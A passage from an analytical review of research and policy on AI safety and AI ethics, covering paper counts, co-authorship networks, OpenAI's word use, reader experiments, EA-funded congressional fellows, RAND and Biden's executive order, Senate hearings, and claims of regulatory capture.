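There is some sign in the counts that ethics grew more slowly. Its share came close to 7% in at least one of the intervening years and was somewhat lower by 2025. At the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, the share for ethics fell to 4.2% in 2025, when the share for safety reached 6.4%. Ethics might have kept growing faster if safety had not become so popular, or some researchers may have begun to describe similar work as safety. The counts cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

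Few of the safety papers were directly about catastrophe. Nearly three-quarters dealt with interpretability (how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the safety work competing with ethics for space at conferences was technical research on how models behave, though many interpretability researchers may have had extinction in mind.

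### How the definition changes the count

Roytburg and Miller counted papers from many of the same conferences but included robustness and explainability in AI safety. They found almost equal numbers over the whole period, 2,874 purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, whereas Silva and Oduro found about twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. Among the papers in both collections, Silva and Oduro's model classified 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of their safety papers as safety.

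Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that AI safety should cover every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, AI safety would include work on social harms such as biased lending, so it could not displace that work. Stanford HAI also groups the two fields together, counting safety as part of Responsible AI. It found 992 Responsible AI papers at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, continuing a rise that began in 2019. These totals don't show whether safety grew faster than the rest of Responsible AI.

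### Research on racial harm

Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to know whether research on racism, particularly on harm to Black people, had grown along with AI safety. They found 254 papers that focused on race. Such papers in ethics rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, but stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers.

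Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. Several papers found that safety measures (filters for toxic language, or training meant to improve a model's behaviour) worked badly for speakers of African American English, but even these papers' abstracts described the problem as one of ethics.

The definitions account for part of this result, because the researchers told the model to class most work on social bias as ethics. They therefore also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract, regardless of the paper's class. Only three of the 254 papers on race described the racial harm in the language of safety. The researchers gave the models only titles and abstracts, so discussions of race in the body of a paper would not have counted.

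Silva and Oduro conclude that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics and leaves out harms to Black people. Their data support the second claim better than the first. Research on racial harm grew fourfold as safety expanded, but safety researchers did not take up the subject. This omission matters for policy if governments rely on safety researchers to decide which tests a new model must pass.

### Two fields that seldom work together

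Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among 4,564 authors who had each published at least two relevant papers. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random.

The paper also describes the links between safety and ethics as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few people is a general feature of the network. About half of the authors had used keywords from both fields, which suggests that shared interests were more common than joint papers.

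The study combines data from 2020 to 2025, so it does not show whether the fields moved apart after ChatGPT's release. Separation also would not show that one field displaced the other, since two groups that rarely work together can both grow.

### "Safety" and "ethics" at OpenAI

Companies' vocabulary may have changed more than academic research. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Each row below includes related forms, such as "safety" and "ethical".

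| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Mentions of safety rose sixfold in the year after ChatGPT's release. These are raw counts, so some of the increase may reflect more or longer articles. But longer articles cannot explain why "ethics" remained rare, appearing in only 16 of the 424 articles. The article that used the word most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title had included it.

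OpenAI used "ethics" more often when addressing researchers. The word appeared in 17% of the 180 research publications that Wilfley and colleagues reviewed. The three publications that used it most date from 2018 to 2020, and OpenAI wrote two of them with outside organisations.

Wilfley and colleagues argue that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, prioritizing technical staff and compliance over questions of justice. But OpenAI barely mentioned ethics on its website even before ChatGPT, so there was little for "safety" to replace. Word counts can also miss what an article is about. A post about reducing racial bias might describe that work as "safety", and many early uses of "policy" in the same articles were the technical term from machine learning. The counts are better evidence of how OpenAI wanted to present its work than of which harms it worked on.

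### Experiments on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the displacement claim on individuals. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. All participants were from the United States except half of those in the second experiment, who were from Britain.

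The researchers assigned one group of participants to read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another to read about immediate harms, and a third to read about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

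The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed average ratings. A dash means the paper gives no result for that measure and experiment.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
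| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Negative results in the last three rows would suggest that the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, but only one of the six results is negative. That fall of 0.42 points narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Study 3, which had more participants, found a small rise, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a real fall of 0.42 is unlikely. Across all groups in Study 3, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

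This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make readers care less about bias or lost jobs. But all the participants, including the control group, had already lived through a year of news about extinction. The experiments could not show how that coverage had affected their views, or how further months of it would.

### Legislators, funders and conference committees

The LessWrong post treats these experiments as proof that the displacement claim is false. Emma Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the result does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

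The participants could rate every risk highly, but institutions have limited time. A Senate committee that spends a morning on rogue AI cannot spend the same morning on tenant screening. Legislators may, however, resist focusing on dramatic risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a warning from the House of Lords that fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

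A new donor can support AI safety without taking money from AI ethics, but a foundation with a fixed budget displaces AI ethics if it moves money from that field to AI safety. Annual totals for each field do not distinguish these cases. Conference programmes have grown so quickly that committees have been able to accept more of both kinds of paper. Keynote places are scarcer, and the studies did not count them.

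The clearest candidate for a case of displacement is in government. Britain's AI Security Institute stopped working on bias in 2025 but kept its research on loss of control. Experiments on newspaper readers could not have predicted that choice, which may have had more to do with politics in Washington than with fear of extinction.

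## Studies of the networks and companies that shaped the policy response

Trying ChatGPT may have alarmed ministers, but it is unlikely to have given them the specific ideas that governments took up in 2023, such as requiring companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. One explanation for where these ideas came from is that a community of people worried about advanced AI already had proposals and trained staff when politicians went looking for them. Another is that AI companies steered the debate towards rules they could accept. Both may be true, since some members of the community also worked for the companies.

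### A community with its own institutions

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts whose knowledge policymakers need. Belfield gave the example of the nuclear scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and applied the term to AI researchers in general. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues applied it to AI safety alone and asked how its members had built and maintained a community.

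Much of that community came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with each donation or hour of work. Its members rank causes by how important they are, how much anyone can do about them, and how neglected they are. AI safety was neglected when only a few hundred people worked on it. It also seemed extremely important to anyone who accepted longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in today's decisions. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) notes that many of the movement's organisations shifted their focus from global poverty to AI risk. Drawing partly on interviews with people in the movement, the paper argues that effective altruism tries to reshape whole fields of expertise as well as fund charities.

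Ahmed and colleagues examined four of the community's activities: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the web forums and takes a job building language models. On the forums, such a student finds like-minded colleagues and a shared vocabulary, and career advisers suggest jobs that might reduce the danger.

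Forecasters estimate when machines will match people and how likely a catastrophe is. A figure such as a 10% chance of extinction is easier to put in a ministerial briefing than a philosophical argument. Some people in the movement distrust such figures. One donor to malaria charities told Taillandier's team that the expected values behind longtermist giving were "kind of like magic numbers".

Research papers turn moral concerns into technical problems, so computer scientists with no interest in philosophy can work on them. Prizes attract outsiders and show them what funders want to know. In September 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the danger from AI.

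Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the community will keep influencing the global debate because its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Their evidence shows that it was well placed to influence the debate. But they did not trace any idea from a forum into a law, so they cannot show that a particular policy would have been different without the community. They also chose not to study other communities in depth, such as AI ethics, which had its own conferences, institutes and foundation grants and might have proved equally well organised.

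*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the same study to warn that a small group that relies heavily on trust and reputation may stop questioning its shared assumptions. This matters more if governments listen to the group. The paper proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge the conclusions.

### Fellows in congressional offices

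Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, reported that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries.

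Open Philanthropy had started the programme, then helped launch a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to run it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, describes the programme. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online. Fellows and host offices then choose each other, and Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work.

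Critics saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had also backed OpenAI early on. They also feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon took no policy positions and turned away donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Fellows and their hosts decided what to work on, including how to audit AI tools for fairness. He added that people who had worked for AI companies were sometimes quite critical of them. Horizon also denies screening applicants by ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

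These rules limit what a donor can ask of a fellow. A donor can still influence which subjects an office can handle well, since a senator with a free AI specialist will probably do more on AI. But Congress passed almost no AI legislation in these years, so the fellows cannot have had much effect on federal statutes. When Schumer and the three senators published joint recommendations in May 2024, their most prominent request was for more public spending on AI research.

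Supporters of fellowships point out that Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In a later article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Bordelon (2023) recounts how Travis Moore once had to work out a congressman's position on a cybersecurity bill. Moore found nobody in Congress who could answer his technical questions, so he asked a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". He went on to found TechCongress, which has placed fellows since 2016 and no longer takes corporate money. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 130 fellows, 35 of whom have become permanent congressional staff. Most of the others leave, and Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Bordelon that this rapid turnover prevents Congress from building lasting expertise.

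Moore's story is a good argument for fellows whom no company pays, but Bordelon's article was mainly about fellows whom companies helped to fund. In July 2023 Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had dinner with the head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and suggested sending AI experts to Congress quickly. Within about two months the association had set up a programme with six fellows, including one each for Heinrich and Rounds, who already had fellows from Horizon. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money. The association said the companies could not choose or place the fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compared the arrangement to large banks paying for staff who work on the Banking Committee.

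### RAND and President Biden's order

The best-documented case of the community's influence is Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. Shortly before Biden signed it, Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Matheny also sat on Horizon's board and on a trust that oversees Anthropic. RAND had received large gifts from Open Philanthropy, including one in October 2023 that Matheny could spend at his discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

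Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, set out these connections in a hostile letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. He also cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" drafts, mainly for the section containing the reporting duty. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

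The match between the testimony and the order, together with Matheny's own statement, is strong evidence that people close to the AI safety community shaped the order's AI safety provisions. The match alone does not show who had the ideas first, because the hearing took place only six weeks before the signing and White House staff may already have settled on similar measures. This evidence has little bearing on the order's sections on discrimination.

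Cruz thought the order would protect established AI companies from competition. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy their "charitable arm"; most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The order's reporting requirement also had a threshold high enough to exempt small start-ups.

### What senators and witnesses took for granted

Testifying gave companies a more public way to influence legislators. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted 15 hours of testimony into themes, usually in passages about three lines long. The table groups the witnesses by the backgrounds she gives.

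| Background | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | 8 |
| Researchers with ties to the technology industry | 3 |
| Former technology company insiders | 2 |
| Other academics | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |
| Total | 21 |

Leach writes that industry representatives were ten of sixteen participants, but her list has 21 names. Eight of them (38%) spoke for technology companies, and three of those eight ran small firms that make or detect synthetic media. Thirteen (62%) had a past or present tie to the industry, but they include Yoshua Bengio, who had called for a pause, and a former OpenAI employee at a hearing for insiders. Industry was the largest group, but it was less dominant than she suggests.

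Nobody on the list represented a trade union or a civil rights organisation, and nobody appeared because an algorithm had refused them a job or a loan. News publishers and broadcasters, however, had a hearing largely about their own grievances.

Leach found that company witnesses and senators both assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies should lead it in keeping with American values. Sam Altman said that future systems might help cure cancer, though current ones could not. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told the senators that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Cory Booker, a Democrat, used the same image.

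The belief that AI was unstoppable made a pause seem unrealistic. When Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, testified in July 2023, Blumenthal mentioned experts' calls for a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." An assumption about national character similarly narrowed the options for regulation. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, warned against copying China's regulations, and IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than of the technology itself.

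This is good evidence of what people at the hearings could say without much disagreement, but weaker evidence that the ideas came from the companies. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, in May, so he did not get the phrase from Dally's testimony at the third, in September. Leach gives representative quotations rather than counts, so it is hard to tell how often anyone objected. She also overstates how passive the senators were. Blumenthal rejected a pause, but that September he and Josh Hawley proposed licences for AI developers, which would have gone well beyond IBM's preferred approach.

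### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Critics of the 2023 debate accused companies of two forms of it. The first was encouraging fear of powerful AI to bring about licensing rules that only large firms could afford to meet. The second was welcoming talk of regulation while making sure that little of it was binding.

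The case for the first accusation rests mainly on who would benefit from licensing. A licence that requires months of testing would inconvenience Microsoft but may put a start-up out of business, and Altman proposed licences himself. But many of the people who raised the alarm stood to gain nothing from licences. Russell worked at a university and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. The moratorium requested in the pause letter would have hurt the leading companies more than any other request, and their leaders mostly did not sign. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) identified 19 executives and investors with unusual power over AI, 18 of whom did not sign the letter. The heads of three leading companies did sign the much less demanding Statement on AI Risk two months later.

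The executives' fears could be both sincere and commercially useful. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an article hostile to the AI safety movement, quotes a 2024 claim by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies had "clearly been heavily influenced" by ideas from the forum. Habryka had reason to exaggerate, but several of these leaders had discussed the dangers long before they had anything to sell.

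The second accusation is stronger. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues contrast the language of 2023, when officials described a turning point for humanity, with the voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and institutes with few powers that followed. They argue that the summits spent too much time on safety tests and not enough on who controlled the technology. This contrast does not prove that companies arranged the outcome. Governments often prefer voluntary measures when they are unsure what to require, and China's progress gave American politicians their own reason to hesitate.

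Companies' actions once binding rules came close are better evidence of what they wanted. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and investors and executives later funded candidates who favoured light national rules. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that an industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas. There they met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung, which wanted Congress to override state AI rules. If the leading companies had stirred up fear to obtain strict licensing, they probably would not have fought strict laws so hard. Their resistance is what we would expect if they wanted regulation to remain mild. Companies did differ, however, and Anthropic gave money to a group that favours stronger safeguards.

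### Executives' language after 2023

Pérez-Urbina mainly wanted to know how the people who run and finance AI companies write about technology. He read 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025, two by each of seven such people, and looked for what he calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems.

He labelled individual sentences and used the labels to score each text. Sentences that expressed the doctrine or dismissed concerns about AI raised the score, while those that contradicted the doctrine, admitted risks or proposed non-technical solutions lowered it. The more forceful kinds of sentence had a weight of two and the others a weight of one, and he calculated all counts per 1,000 words. For example, a 2,000-word text might have six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress (weight two) and four that put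 efficiency above everything else (weight one). Its favourable score would be 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. If its unfavourable score were 5, its final score would be 8 − 5 = 3, or mildly supportive of the doctrine.

Scores rose between the first and second text for five of the seven authors. Google's Sundar Pichai is the clearest example of the move from safety to opportunity. In 2020 he wrote that good regulation would consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". In 2025, writing about the Paris summit, he wanted policy that addressed risks "without stymying innovation". The investor Vinod Khosla moved from a neutral text in 2017 to a strongly enthusiastic one in 2024. The seven authors acknowledged risks in 13 of their 14 texts, but then justified them, played them down or offered a technical fix.

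Pérez-Urbina attributes the change to commercial competition, rivalry with China, impressive new models and a reaction against the safety debate of 2023. His figures support a change after ChatGPT less firmly than he implies. Only Pichai and Khosla have one text from before the release and one from after it. The other five authors published both of their texts either before it or after it. He notes that four of the five texts that did most to marginalise concerns came after the release, but since ten of all 14 texts did, three or four of those five would be expected by chance.

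Dario Amodei's most cautious text was his speech about Anthropic's safety policy at Bletchley Park, and a year later he wrote an essay about the good that AI might do. The difference may reflect the occasions rather than a change of mind. Mustafa Suleyman, who had joined Microsoft by the time of the study, moved the other way, towards more emphasis on controlling AI. The study documents a louder and more divided debate among executives, with a general drift towards optimism. Pérez-Urbina does not claim that their words changed policy, and Pichai's 2025 text came after Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order.

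### Timing and content

Belfield lists five conditions from the political scientist Mai'a Cross that help experts influence policy. Experts have more influence when the issue is uncertain and prominent, when they have access to decision-makers, and when the policy field is coherent. It also helps if they get involved early, while officials still treat the matter as technical, and if they are more credible and united than their rivals. By late 2022 the AI safety community had reasonable access in London and Washington, and the rules for advanced models had not yet been written. Its issue was not yet prominent, but ChatGPT made it so within months.

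The community's preparation explains the content of policy better than its timing. Open Philanthropy awarded nearly $3 million for its policy fellowship in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, and people had been writing about loss of control over AI for two decades. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that FTX's money helped bring these ideas into the mainstream in 2022. The money probably strengthened the community's organisations, but FTX had collapsed before governments began to act. Without ChatGPT or something like it, staff in the offices the fellows joined would have been much less interested in their subject.

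Company influence does not explain the timing of the first wave either. Mundie proposed the AAAS fellowship because Congress was already intensely interested in AI, a situation he called a "once in a hundred years phenomenon". Companies' preferences help explain why the 2023 measures were mostly voluntary and why no government imposed a pause. They may also explain part of the retreat in 2025, although Trump had his own political reasons for reversing Biden's policy.

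Britain's AI Safety Institute fits a combination of the two explanations. Researchers and their allies supplied the idea of testing advanced models for catastrophic risks, and the institute could test them only if the companies agreed. Neither explanation accounts for most of the AI laws that American states passed. Nearly half of those passed in 2025 restricted deepfakes, a problem that legislators could recognize without help from fellows or executives.
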